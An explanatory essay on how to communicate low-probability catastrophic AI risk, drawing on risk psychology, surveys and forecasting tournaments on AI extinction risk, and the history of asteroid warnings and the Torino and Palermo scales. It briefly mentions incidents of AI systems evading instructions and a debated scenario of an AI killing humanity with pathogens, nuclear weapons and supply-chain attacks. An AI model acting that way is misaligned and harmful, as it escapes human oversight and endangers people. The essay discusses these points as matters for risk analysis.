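# Communicating low-probability catastrophic AI risk without seeming like science fiction

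## Why warnings of rare catastrophes are hard to believe

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that artificial intelligence causes or enables harm on the scale of mass death or worse. It includes extinction risk, the chance that all or nearly all humans die. Computer scientists, philosophers and heads of AI companies have warned publicly of both. Such an event has never happened, specialists' estimates of its probability differ by orders of magnitude, and most listeners first encountered the idea in a film. Astronomers who study asteroid impacts once had a similar reception. Seismologists and public health agencies deal with more familiar hazards, but they too must warn of events that usually do not happen.

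### Risk, expected loss and hazard scales

In the technical sense, risk combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences. Multiplying the two gives the expected loss, which is the average harm over many repetitions of the same gamble. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites the international standard ISO 31000 for the advice to rank risks by expected loss.

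A forecasting tournament held in 2022 supplies figures for an example. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction, recruited 169 people for it. Eighty were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, mostly on short-range political and economic questions. The others were specialists in AI and other hazards. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the superforecasters' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 as 0.38%. With a world population of 8 billion, the expected loss is

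0.0038 × 8,000,000,000 = 30,400,000 deaths,

or about 390,000 a year until 2100, roughly a third of the yearly toll on the world's roads. The superforecasters were the sceptical side of the tournament. Even so, when the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among the threats to human survival, they gave AI the largest share.

This calculation has known weaknesses. Its result is proportional to the probability used, so 0.38% gives 30 million expected deaths, the AI specialists' median of 3% gives 240 million, and the superforecasters' figure of 0.0001% for extinction by 2030 gives 8,000. The average also hides the fact that this cause would kill either everyone or, far more probably, nobody. And a speaker can make any probability look important by naming a large enough loss. Philosophers call the extreme case Pascal's mugging, after a story in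 which a stranger talks a man out of his wallet with an almost certainly false promise of an astronomical reward. Listeners can therefore reasonably ask where the 0.38% came from.

Officials seldom publish such sums. Many use a hazard scale, a short list of graded levels that turns a technical assessment into a public rating. An event scale rates something that has happened, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's scale for nuclear accidents does, with Chernobyl and Fukushima at its top level. Forecast scales, such as the Torino scale for asteroids, rate something that may happen. A forecast rating combines probability and consequence in one number, so the same middling level may stand for a likely small harm or an unlikely enormous one. It is also much harder to vindicate than an event rating, which anyone can compare with the damage. If forecasters issue ten warnings, each about an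 event with a true probability of 10%, on average nine will look like false alarms even though the forecasters made no mistake.

### How people judge rare threats

Hardly anyone multiplies. Psychologists have caught people ignoring rare dangers and overreacting to them, sometimes the same dangers.

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in the 1970s that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut they named the availability heuristic. People therefore overestimate deaths from tornadoes and underestimate deaths from diabetes. A catastrophe without precedent offers no examples, so this shortcut should lead people to judge its probability as close to zero. But people also remember stories. In *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*, the political scientist Drezner argues that history contains so few world-ending events that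 people, including experts, draw on invented ones. He cites Ian Hogarth, co-author of a yearly report on the state of AI, who used *Jurassic Park* in a newspaper essay warning about the technology. Drezner argues this in an essay and doesn't measure it, but his explanation accounts for why the same lack of precedent leaves some people unmoved and others picturing killer robots.

How much weight people give a rare outcome also depends on how they learn the odds. Ralph Hertwig and colleagues found in 2004 that people who read a description of a gamble, with a small probability stated, gave the rare outcome too much weight when they chose. People who learned about the gamble by sampling its results gave the rare outcome too little weight, partly because a short run of draws often does not contain it. A warning about AI describes a risk to people whose daily use of a chatbot resembles a long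 run of draws without a catastrophe.

In the 1980s, the psychologist Paul Slovic found that two factors explained most of the variation in how people rated hazards. The first, dread, is high for hazards that feel uncontrollable, fatal and capable of killing many people at once. The second, unfamiliarity, is high for hazards that are new, invisible, slow to show their effects or poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both, and people wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded more. An AI catastrophe would presumably score high on both too. On Slovic's account, the public should then be more alarmed about it than the estimated risk warrants, so the disbelief needs another explanation. The two factors may describe only how people rate hazards they already accept as real.

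Strong emotion also makes people insensitive to probability, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls probability neglect. In an experiment by Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, participants would pay about $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a painful electric shock, and only $10 to avoid a 99% chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, they would pay $1 and $18. It may therefore be hard for a frightening message about a one-in-a-thousand event to produce alarm in proportion to the risk, because listeners may be either fully alarmed or, once they decide the event will not happen, not alarmed at all.

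People also reject claims that sound absurd before weighing them. This habit usually saves time, since predictions of the end of the world have a poor record, but it works badly when technology makes strange things true. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of expert opinion carried out in 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom (2016) noted that some people ignored the risks of superintelligent AI or "considered [them] science fiction". The attitude persisted a decade later, even among AI researchers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), an October 2023 survey of 2,778 published AI researchers, 55% of those asked about other people's concerns over future AI risks attributed them largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. Yet most respondents in the same survey gave extremely bad outcomes, such as human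 extinction, a probability of at least 5%. A few forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued that society may spend too little on preventing the risk because it sounds odd.

### What "science fiction" means as a charge

Critics who call a warning "science fiction" may mean any of five things, and answering one usually doesn't answer the others.

The mildest objection is that the warning resembles a film. Drezner quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who divided the AI safety community into people with addressable concerns about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times". The resemblance is not evidence either way, since a screenwriter's use of an idea does not make it less likely. Speakers can address this objection by changing their comparisons and vocabulary. Green's remark also includes a fair suspicion, though, that the speaker finds the scenario probable because it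 is vivid.

A better objection is that nobody has explained how the catastrophe would happen. Sceptics in the 2022 tournament pointed to the logistics of killing everyone, including millions of people in remote places whom an AI would have little reason to pursue. Others replied that an AI could use engineered pathogens, nuclear weapons and attacks on supply chains. To answer this objection, a speaker has to set out the causal steps and let critics attack them; more careful wording will not help. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, suggest that much of the dispute is about these steps. They used language models to break down arguments from hundreds of podcast interviews into premises, and found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagreed on mechanisms and forecasts but rarely on current facts. Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer and prominent sceptic, expects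 countermeasures to keep pace, with personal AI assistants screening out manipulative systems much as spam filters screen out junk email. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy replies, in effect, that humanity would get no second chance if its defences against extinction failed.

The critic may instead mean that there is no evidence. For most hazards, the obvious evidence is how often they have happened before, but no such record can exist for human extinction. A speaker can offer evidence about parts of the risk, from tests of what present systems can do and records of incidents in which they evaded instructions. This only partly answers the critic because, if Koçak and colleagues are right, two people can accept all of this evidence and still disagree about what follows from it.

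A warning with no date has a different problem, because no experience could count against it. A speaker can fix this by naming the period in which the catastrophe is expected, and preferably a smaller event that should happen first if the warning is sound. However, a speaker who gives a date can be publicly wrong.

Finally, warnings are hard to believe when listeners suspect that the speaker gains from being believed. An AI company that calls its product dangerous also implies that it is powerful, and a campaign group needs donors. Better arguments do little to reduce this suspicion, but it helps to disclose the speaker's interests and to have agreement from people who don't stand to gain. Company insiders are a difficult case because they are the best informed and also have the most at stake. The problem arose again in September 2026 with the estimates reported in articles such as CBS News'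 *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"*.

### How probable specialists think an AI catastrophe is

The phrase "low-probability catastrophe" fits asteroids without argument. For AI it takes one side of a dispute.

The two best-known sets of estimates were made before most of the systems in use today existed. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 1,321 researchers estimated how likely future advances in AI were to wipe out humanity or to cause a comparably lasting and serious loss of human power. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, and other wordings of the question produced medians of 5% or 10%. The answers varied widely, and Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, calculates that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

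Participants in the 2022 tournament forecast narrower outcomes by set dates. The AI specialists' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 3%, about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, the medians were 12% and 2.13%. The gap was proportionally wider for such a catastrophe by 2030, at 0.35% against 0.01%. Participants had four months and a financial incentive to persuade one another, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's forecasts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups did equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. It is also disputed whether such long-range forecasts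 are reliable enough to build a public rating on.

Newer surveys have not narrowed the range. The largest figures come from a study by Saeri and colleagues, part of an AI risk research programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Between September and November 2025, they consulted 272 specialists from 37 countries using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. For each of 24 AI risks, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial loss, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible such as democratic norms. Assuming that governments and companies carry on as they are, participants gave 18 of the 24 risks a mean probability of at least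 10% of reaching that level by 2030. The mean was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21.0% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks. With practical, affordable countermeasures, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%.

These numbers look far more alarming than the tournament's, probably in large part because the two studies define catastrophe differently. The tournament's threshold was about 800 million deaths. Here, a loss of $100 billion counts even if nobody dies. The researchers had first set that threshold at $10 billion, but raised it because some of the risks already cost more than that each year. The participants were risk specialists, some of whom had put themselves forward, and each rated only the risks in their own field. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge all this and add that readers should not combine the 18 figures into a chance that at least one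 catastrophe occurs. These qualifications are less likely to reach readers than the headline figure. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the plain-language summary, gives the 10% figure in its first takeaway and defines catastrophe further down.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed a panel in May and June 2026, again using the stricter threshold of more than a tenth of humanity dead within five years. The experts' median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2% if AI remains a capable assistant in 2030, and 10% if by then it matches or surpasses the best humans across mental and physical tasks. Some of the disagreement about danger therefore comes from disagreement about how fast AI will advance. The panel also estimated the probability of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion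 in damage by 2050. Experts put that at 62%, superforecasters at 70% and members of the public at only 35%.

| Source | Respondents | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hadshar | Superforecasters; AI specialists (2022) | Extinction | By 2100 | 0.38%; 3% |
| Hadshar | Superforecasters; AI specialists (2022) | Over 10% of humans die within five years | By 2100 | 2.13%; 12% |
| Grace and colleagues | AI researchers (2023) | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | None stated | 5% |
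| Saeri and colleagues | AI risk specialists (2025) | Over 1 million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or comparable intangible harm | By 2030 | At least 10% for each of 18 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | AI experts (2026) | Over 10% of humans die within five years | By 2100 | 2% with slow progress; 10% with rapid |

All the estimates are medians except those of Saeri and colleagues, which are means.

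Estimates vary more between individuals than between groups. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) collects published estimates of the probability of "doom", a word people define differently, and they range from LeCun's under 0.01% to Yampolskiy's 99.9%. The median can also vary widely depending on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at a public event at Harvard arrived with a median estimate of around 50%, on a question adapted from one that AI researchers had answered with 5%. People who ask chatbots will find more agreement than exists among humans. Kauk asked 241 language models, and their median estimate was 10%, with nine-tenths of them between 3.5% and 15.8%. Kauk thinks their answers probably reflect what people have written, including expert polls.

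A speaker who accepts LeCun's estimate has almost nothing to warn about. One who accepts the superforecasters' estimate faces the classic problem of rare risks, which is that listeners round a fraction of a percent down to zero. A speaker who puts the risk at 10% or more has a different difficulty, because 10% is not small by public safety standards. Saeri and colleagues write that such a probability of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under many risk-management frameworks. Some listeners will therefore take "low-probability" as an admission that the risk is small, while others will think it exaggerates the risk.

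The best-known warning avoids the disagreement by giving no numbers, so someone who puts the risk at 1% and someone who puts it at 50% could both sign it. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement signed by hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. As quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), it calls for making the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority", in the same class as nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers to society as a whole.

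The statement compares AI, an unfamiliar danger, with pandemics and nuclear war, which listeners remember, nobody regards as fiction, and governments already have budgets and staff to address. The comparison ranks priorities without giving probabilities, but it is reasonably consistent with the sceptics' own figures. In 2022, superforecasters put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% from nuclear weapons, 2.13% from AI and 1.8% from pathogens, and they rated AI the most likely of the three to cause extinction. Of the five complaints behind the label "science fiction", the statement addresses only the resemblance to films. It gives no mechanism, evidence or date, and because company heads were among its signatories, the suspicion of self-interest remained.

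## Asteroid impacts: from ridicule to the Torino scale

An asteroid 2 kilometres wide could put enough dust into the atmosphere to ruin harvests around the world. One of that size hits the Earth once or twice in a million years. Morrison (2005), a NASA astronomer, estimates in *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* that this gives each person roughly a one-in-a-million chance per year of dying in an impact, about the same as the risk of dying on a return airline flight. Nobody in recorded history has lived through such a disaster, so Morrison thinks the yearly average means nothing to most people, and that what matters to society is when and where the next impact will come. Astronomers can find this out by locating asteroids one at a time and calculating their paths. For most of the twentieth century, governments showed little interest in paying for the search.

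### From the dinosaurs to a NASA programme

A few scientists had written about the danger of asteroid impacts since the 1940s, and novelists and film-makers used it in the 1970s, but none of this affected policy. In 1980 the physicist Luis Alvarez, his son Walter, a geologist, and their collaborators proposed that an asteroid about 10 kilometres wide had struck the Earth 65 million years ago and killed the dinosaurs. Their evidence was a layer of rock at Gubbio, in Italy, with an unusual amount of iridium, a metal that is rare in the Earth's crust.

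Scientists took longer to discuss impacts as a present danger. *History of the Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1998) is a first-hand account by the astronomer Clark Chapman, who took part in much of what followed. At a NASA workshop in 1981, he and others estimated the odds of an impact that could end civilisation, and later work changed their estimate little. But the chairman, the geologist Eugene Shoemaker, had too much other work and never finished the report. In 1988 Chapman and Morrison offered a paper on the modern hazard to a conference about the dinosaur extinction. The organisers rejected it at first, partly because they feared it would distort discussion of the ancient impact, but eventually gave them space for a poster.

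In 1989 a small asteroid, later named Asclepius, passed the Earth. NASA announced a near miss and said the asteroid would have hit if it had arrived six hours earlier. This was wrong, because the asteroid's orbit does not quite cross the Earth's. Many other asteroids also pass much closer without anyone noticing. The announcement still made headlines around the world. Later that year a mistranslated wire story led Chinese television to report that an asteroid was about to hit China.

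Talk of asteroid impacts often met with laughter, which Chapman and his colleagues called the "giggle factor". When the American vice president, Dan Quayle, expressed concern about impacts in a speech to aerospace engineers, columnists and humorists mocked him. Congress was more receptive. Morrison briefed about 25 congressional staff, the engineers' professional institute lobbied, and in September 1990 a House of Representatives committee directed NASA to study how to find and stop dangerous asteroids. The committee conceded that the chance of a large impact was "extremely small" but argued that the consequences made it prudent to investigate. NASA later described George Brown, the committee's chairman, as the strongest supporter in Congress of what became the search programme.

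Two expert groups reported in 1992. Morrison's committee proposed a "Spaceguard Survey", a name borrowed from Arthur C. Clarke's novel *Rendezvous with Rama*. Six telescopes, costing $50 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, would find 90% of the Earth-crossing asteroids more than 1 kilometre wide within 25 years. The other group met at Los Alamos, the nuclear weapons laboratory, to discuss interception. Edward Teller, a champion of the "Star Wars" missile defence programme, was a prominent participant. Relying on a flawed analysis by Teller's colleague Lowell Wood, many of the weapons researchers arrived with plans to shoot down asteroids so small that they burn up harmlessly in the atmosphere. The organisers kept reporters out, which made the reporters more suspicious. A *Wall Street Journal* headline read "Never mind the peace dividend, the killer asteroids are coming!"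 Critics suspected that weapons scientists wanted a new enemy after the Cold War, and that astronomers wanted telescopes.

NASA printed few copies of the two reports, issued no press release and declined to build the telescopes. The official in charge of planetary science thought the search competed with the basic research he preferred. In early 1993 Paul Slovic, the psychologist who had identified dread as a factor in how people rate hazards, found that only 25% of the public had heard of the impact hazard. His respondents were fairly respectful of the scientists' facts but cautious about plans to act on them, especially military ones.

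Then, in July 1994, a comet named Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter. Astronomers had predicted the collision the year before, and people followed it live over the young World Wide Web. It left black spots as large as the Earth, which amateurs could see with small telescopes. Linda Billings, who later became a communications consultant to NASA, watched from an open house at the Naval Observatory in Washington. "We had solid evidence that impacts occur," she recalls in Scientific American's *Are We Doing Enough to Protect Earth from Asteroids?*

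The comet impacts on Jupiter made the asteroid hazard believable, but they did not get a search funded. Before the last fragments struck, Congress asked NASA for a plan to find the most dangerous asteroids. Shoemaker's committee produced a ten-year plan that would cost about $60 million, less than the 1992 proposal. NASA sent it to Congress in August 1995 but recommended against starting it because money was short. By then a different party controlled Congress and public fascination with the comet had faded. Nobody held a hearing on the plan.

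By April 1998 NASA had adopted a goal of finding 90% of kilometre-sized asteroids within ten years, but was spending less than $2 million a year on searches. A false alarm that March had revived interest in Congress. On 21 May a House subcommittee held a hearing, listed in NASA's *U.S. Congressional Hearings and Statements* (2008) as "Asteroids: Perils and Opportunities", at which members of both parties criticised the agency's inattention. NASA promised to roughly double its spending, and in July it announced a new office for the work at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) in California. Official histories such as Landis, Johnson and Fast's *NASA's Near-Earth Object (NEO) Observations Program* credit Congress with setting the 90% goal, but Chapman's 1998 account places the goal in NASA's own strategic plan before the hearing.

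The survey cost NASA about $3 million a year, according to Morrison, and used existing telescopes. It reached its 90% target at the end of 2010, two years late. In 2005 Congress had added a harder target, 90% of objects at least 140 metres wide by 2020, and astronomers fell far short of it. NASA established its Planetary Defense Coordination Office in 2016.

NASA already had its goal when *Deep Impact* and *Armageddon* opened in May and July 1998, so the films probably did not prompt the programme. It had also arranged a meeting to review its searches before the March alarm occurred. The films probably did more for public awareness. Chapman wrote in October 1998 that few people remained unaware of the hazard, and he thought the films were starting to force officials to take it more seriously. But the films followed the alarm so closely that nobody can separate their effects from the alarm's.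 They also gave sceptics a new reason for distrust. An Associated Press reporter pursued an unfounded suspicion that the astronomer behind the alarm had created it to promote one of the films.

### The 1997 XF11 affair

That astronomer was Brian Marsden, director of the Minor Planet Center in Massachusetts, which collects asteroid observations from around the world for the International Astronomical Union (IAU). On 11 March 1998 he sent astronomers a circular about 1997 XF11, an asteroid more than a kilometre wide that a telescope in Arizona had discovered in December. He wrote that it would pass about 46,000 kilometres from the Earth in October 2028 and was "virtually certain" to come closer than the Moon. Journalists also read these circulars, so Marsden had prepared a press sheet, in which he called the chance of a collision small but "not entirely out of the question". By evening the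 story was on television news, and the next day it was on front pages worldwide.

Marsden gave no probability. *1997XF11 status 12June98* (1998), a note written three months later, calls his phrase "largely subjective", because his centre had not calculated a probability. Other astronomers worked one out from his words. According to *The Asteroid/Comet Impact Hazard* (Chapman, 1999), they compared the area of the Earth's disc with that of a circle as wide as the stated uncertainty, and got a chance of at least one in a thousand. That was ten times the chance that any undiscovered asteroid of this size would hit within the same 30 years. The method was wrong for this asteroid, because the region where it might pass was nothing like a circle.

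Don Yeomans and Paul Chodas at JPL had reason to be sceptical. In 1992 Marsden had made a rough calculation and told reporters that Comet Swift-Tuttle had a 1-in-10,000 chance of hitting the Earth early in the 22nd century, and Yeomans had shown that it would miss. This time they asked for the latest observations and found within hours that the probability of an impact in 2028 was essentially zero. That evening two astronomers asked Marsden to publish a correction. He refused, and at noon the next day he was still telling reporters that the asteroid could hit. He changed his prediction late on 12 March, after a JPL team had found the asteroid in photographs from 1990. JPL's *Asteroid Will Miss Earth by "Comfortable Distance" in 2028* (1998) put the probability at zero and the miss distance at about 600,000 miles, more than twice the distance to the Moon.

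Newspapers reported that the old photographs had removed the danger. *The Asteroid Impact Scare of Mid-March 1998* (Chapman, 1998) argues that the announcement never had any basis, because the observations available by late December already ruled out a collision in 2028, but nobody had done the calculation. Marsden's practice was to hold new data for a month, and he published his result without first showing it to anyone outside his centre.

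Marsden defended himself that October in a talk to British amateur astronomers, printed in *1997 XF11* (Marsden, 1999). He argued that the announcement had worked because astronomers quickly found the 1990 photographs once his centre had posted the asteroid's position for that year. He admitted that "virtually certain" was perhaps a little strong; a later analysis of the same data put the chance of a pass inside the Moon's orbit at 72%. A collision in 2028 would have needed highly unusual circumstances, but there was a chance of almost 1 in 100,000 that a close pass that year would put the asteroid on course to hit Earth some years later.

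The evidence supports him on this last point. *Quantifying the Risk Posed by Potential Earth Impacts* (Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, 2002) reports that the observations made up to 4 March 1998 allowed several possible impacts between 2039 and 2048, with a combined probability of 2.6 in 100,000. Chapman's claim that those observations ruled out a hit at any time in the foreseeable future was therefore too strong. But the possible impacts were in different years from the one in the headlines, and their combined probability was about one-fortieth of the figure in circulation.

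The affair did little material harm. Chapman pointed out that it had not led anyone to spend public money on a response, as some failed earthquake forecasts had, and that the odds had only moved from very unlikely to zero. Daniel Schorr, a commentator on American public radio, asked, "couldn't they have waited a few days before scaring us half to death?" Chapman thought astronomers had lost some credibility, though nobody measured how much.

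Richard Binzel, an astronomer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recalls in MIT News' *Revised asteroid scale aids understanding of impact risk* that an IAU working group debated whether to delay announcing possible collisions, or even keep them secret, and decided firmly on openness. Chapman wanted data released as fast as possible and results checked by other experts before publication. The IAU set up a voluntary review in which specialists would assess a prediction within 72 hours. When astronomers found in 1999 that another asteroid, 1999 AN10, had a small chance of hitting Earth, Chapman judged that they handled it more soberly.

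Computers later took over much of the work. JPL's *Twenty Years of Tracking Near-Earth Objects* (2018) describes Sentry, a system that checks every known object for possible impacts over the next hundred years and puts the results on a public list. Further observations usually rule out the impact, and the object comes off the list. Because anyone can follow this process, astronomers seldom have to choose between a dramatic announcement and silence.

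### How the Torino scale works

Openness meant the public would hear about many asteroids that were going to miss, so astronomers needed a short way to say how seriously to take each one. Binzel had already proposed a five-point index, on which he scored 1997 XF11 at 3.5 before the correction. In 1999 the IAU working group adopted his 0-to-10 scale at a meeting in Torino (Turin), Italy.

To rate an object, astronomers first estimate the energy it would release, in megatons of TNT. This is half its mass multiplied by the square of its speed. The orbit gives the speed precisely, but astronomers usually have to infer the mass from the object's brightness, and that estimate is typically good to within a factor of about two. Next they calculate the probability of a collision. Many slightly different orbits fit the observations, and the probability depends on how many of them meet the Earth. Binzel's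 chart plots energy on one axis and probability on the other. Lines divide the chart into regions, each with a level, and the levels fall into five colour zones.

The JPL office, now called NASA's Center for Near-Earth Object Studies (CNEOS), publishes the official definitions. The table condenses the wording in CNEOS's *Torino Scale*.

| Level | Zone | What astronomers forecast | Advice |
|---|---|---|---|
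| 0 | White: no hazard | Effectively no chance of a collision, or an object too small to do much damage | None |
| 1 | Green: normal | A routine discovery; a collision is extremely unlikely | No public attention or concern |
| 2 | Yellow: meriting attention by astronomers | A somewhat close pass; a collision is very unlikely | Attention by astronomers only |
| 3 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision causing localised destruction | Attention by public and officials if less than 10 years away |
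| 4 | Yellow | At least a 1% chance of a collision causing regional devastation | Attention by public and officials if less than 10 years away |
| 5 | Orange: threatening | A serious but uncertain threat of regional devastation | Government contingency planning may be warranted if less than 10 years away |
| 6 | Orange | A serious but uncertain threat of global catastrophe from a large object | Government contingency planning may be warranted if less than 30 years away |
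| 7 | Orange | A very close encounter this century, with an unprecedented but uncertain threat of global catastrophe | International contingency planning is warranted |
| 8 | Red: certain collision | Localised destruction, or possibly a tsunami | None stated; happens once in 50 to several thousand years |
| 9 | Red | Unprecedented regional devastation, or the threat of a major tsunami | None stated; happens once in 10,000 to 100,000 years |
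| 10 | Red | A global climatic catastrophe that may threaten civilisation | None stated; happens once in 100,000 years or less often |

A higher Torino level does not always mean greater danger. Level 7, a possible global catastrophe, could easily have a larger expected loss than level 8, a certain collision with local damage. The 1908 explosion over Tunguska in Siberia released about 15 megatons and killed a couple of people at most, yet with a correct forecast it would have rated 8. Any object with an impact energy below 1 megaton rates 0, even if it is sure to hit. The asteroid that exploded over Chelyabinsk, Russia, in 2013 released about 0.45 megatons and injured 1,600 people, but it would have rated 0 even with a perfect forecast.

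Comparing the Torino scale to the Richter scale, as MIT News does, can also mislead, because the Richter scale measures earthquakes that have already happened. An earthquake's magnitude changes little once measured, whereas a Torino rating normally changes within days or weeks.

### From "concern" to "attention by astronomers"

The original version described objects in the yellow zone as "meriting concern". Critics said that this frightened people, which Binzel acknowledged was "the opposite of what was intended". After consulting astronomers for nearly a year, he and his colleagues published new wording in late 2004, without changing the calculations, and publicised it the following April. The yellow zone became "meriting attention by astronomers", and for levels 1 to 4 they added that new observations would very likely bring the rating down to 0.

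The addition dealt with a misunderstanding that Yeomans describes in Astronomy's *Impact risk scale revised*. The public sees NASA predict an impact one day and withdraw it the next, and concludes that NASA made a mistake. Yeomans prefers to compare the process to tracking a hurricane. Forecasters cannot rule out that a storm far out in the Atlantic will hit Miami, but later they can. With asteroids, the probability of impact often rises before it falls to zero. As observations narrow the range of possible paths, the Earth takes up a larger share of that range, until the range no longer includes it. A rising probability can therefore look like worsening news even when the asteroid will miss.

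The asteroid now called Apophis received the highest Torino rating so far just after the new wording appeared in print. In December 2004 astronomers estimated a 2.7% chance that it would hit the Earth in April 2029. It rated 4 because the chance was above 1% and the object was large enough to devastate a region. Under the old wording, it would have merited concern. Under the new wording, as Binzel explained to Rayl (2005), a level 4 object merits the attention of the public and officials only if the encounter is less than ten years away, and this one was 24 years away. Within a week Apophis had dropped below level 4, and later observations lowered its rating to 0.

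### The Palermo scale

Specialists found the Torino scale too coarse for deciding which of many objects to observe first. In 2002 Chesley, Chodas and colleagues, who include Yeomans, published a second scale and named it after Palermo, where an observatory had discovered the first asteroid. It compares a possible impact with the background risk, which is how often impacts of that size happen anyway:

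PS = log10[IP / (fB × T)]

fB = 0.03 × E^(−0.8)

PS is the rating on the Palermo scale. IP is the probability of the possible impact, T is the number of years until it would happen, and E is its energy in megatons. fB is the background frequency, the expected number of impacts per year with at least that energy. Multiplying fB by T gives approximately the chance that some asteroid or comet will hit with at least that energy before that date. The ratio of IP to this background chance varies from less than one in a hundred billion to more than one in ten, so the scale uses its logarithm, and each whole step means a factor of ten.

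For Apophis in December 2004, IP was 0.027, T was 24 years and E was about 1,500 megatons as then estimated:

fB = 0.03 × 1,500^(−0.8) ≈ 0.000086 a year, or one impact in about 11,600 years

fB × T ≈ 0.000086 × 24 ≈ 0.0021

IP / (fB × T) ≈ 0.027 / 0.0021 ≈ 13

PS ≈ log10(13) ≈ 1.1

In other words, a hit by Apophis in 2029 was about 13 times as likely as a hit by any object of that energy or more in the intervening 24 years. Astronomers found this remarkable because a rating of 0 already means that one object is as dangerous as the whole background. A collision was still unlikely, with a 97.3% chance of a miss.

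Comparing a threat with the background risk also keeps remote possibilities in proportion. Eros, a very large asteroid, has perhaps a one-in-a-million chance of hitting the Earth around a million years from now. Multiplying that probability by the impact energy gives an expected 160 megatons, which sounds alarming. But Eros has a Palermo rating of only −3.9, because the Earth can expect other large impacts over a million years.

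A Palermo rating depends on fB, the background rate of impacts, and the main evidence for that rate is the craters on the Moon. There is no such record for AI catastrophes, so anyone calculating a Palermo rating for one would have to make up the background rate.

### Two scales for two audiences

Chesley and colleagues meant their Palermo scale for specialists, and they explained why the public Torino scale did not suit that audience. A Torino rating is the same whether the impact would come in 90 days or 90 years. If the Apophis encounter had been 2.4 years away, with the same probability, its Palermo rating would have risen from 1.1 to 2.1, while its Torino rating would have stayed at 4. Because the Torino scale uses whole numbers, it also hides differences between objects at the same level and exaggerates differences between objects just either side of a boundary. Almost every object that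 specialists need to rank gets a Torino rating of 0. They added that these same features make the Torino scale better for a wide audience, which has no use for decimals, logarithms and negative numbers.

The public came across the technical Palermo scale anyway. In July 2002 an asteroid named 2002 NT7 became the first to receive a positive Palermo rating, and prominent British and American news outlets reported it as a likely threat. Its Torino rating was on the border between 0 and 1. The Palermo scale was only about a year old, so Mulligan and Chapman, in *Communicating about Cosmic Catastrophes*, compare the excitement about this "first" to calling a plane crash in 2001 the worst transport disaster of the century. CNN switched to the Torino rating within hours, but coverage remained confused.

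Seismologists argue among themselves about how to measure earthquakes but give the public one number, and Mulligan and Chapman wanted astronomers to do the same. They also noticed that adding 2.5 to a Palermo rating and rounding usually gives a Torino level close to the official one. For Apophis this gives 1.1 + 2.5 = 3.6, which rounds to 4. Astronomers could therefore improve the technical definition without changing the scale that the public sees.

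### Criticisms of the Torino scale

*Asteroid Threat Scale Revised* reports that some critics find the scale too complex but also think the risks are too varied for simple numbers and colours. These complaints call for opposite changes. Others have proposed a scale with two or three dimensions, which would show probability and damage separately. Mulligan and Chapman reply that no other public hazard scale works that way and that even educated people struggle with two-dimensional graphs. The scale's number also doesn't show how far off a possible impact is. The advice at levels 3 to 6 partly makes up for this because it depends on the date, but a headline that gives only the number will leave it out.

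Billings criticizes the scientists' vocabulary. In *Risk, hazard, and threat*, an interview on the podcast Spacepod, she distinguishes the three words and advises researchers on using them accurately with non-experts. In common technical usage, near-Earth asteroids as a group are a hazard, risk combines the probability and consequences of an impact, and a threat is a particular object that may be heading for Earth. Past statements by experts support her concern, since a journalist who faithfully repeated NASA's "near miss" in 1989 or Marsden's "virtually certain" in 1998 would have misled the public.

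Mulligan and Chapman also criticized the advice. The original text told readers to monitor a level 1 object carefully, which only astronomers could do. They suggested separate guidance for astronomers, officials and ordinary citizens, and the 2004 wording partly provided this. Ten years later a workshop of the International Asteroid Warning Network, a group of observatories and space agencies, recommended a new "non-probabilistic" scale (Landis and Spahr 2015, *Communications Guidelines*). Such a scale would spare readers the small percentages, but it could not easily show why one object deserves more attention than another of the same size.

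A more awkward problem is that every asteroid rated above 0 has so far missed. Deen and Lam (2026), in *2024 YR4*, write that only a handful of asteroids reach level 1 each year and that just three have ever gone higher: Apophis at 4, 2024 YR4 at 3 and 2004 VD17 at 2. People might learn from this to ignore the scale, but the misses do not show that the forecasts were wrong. Even at the peak impact probabilities of 2.7% for Apophis and 3.1% for 2024 YR4, there was a 94% chance that both would miss. Astronomers also tell the public in advance to expect the rating to fall, so they can present the fall as a successful prediction.

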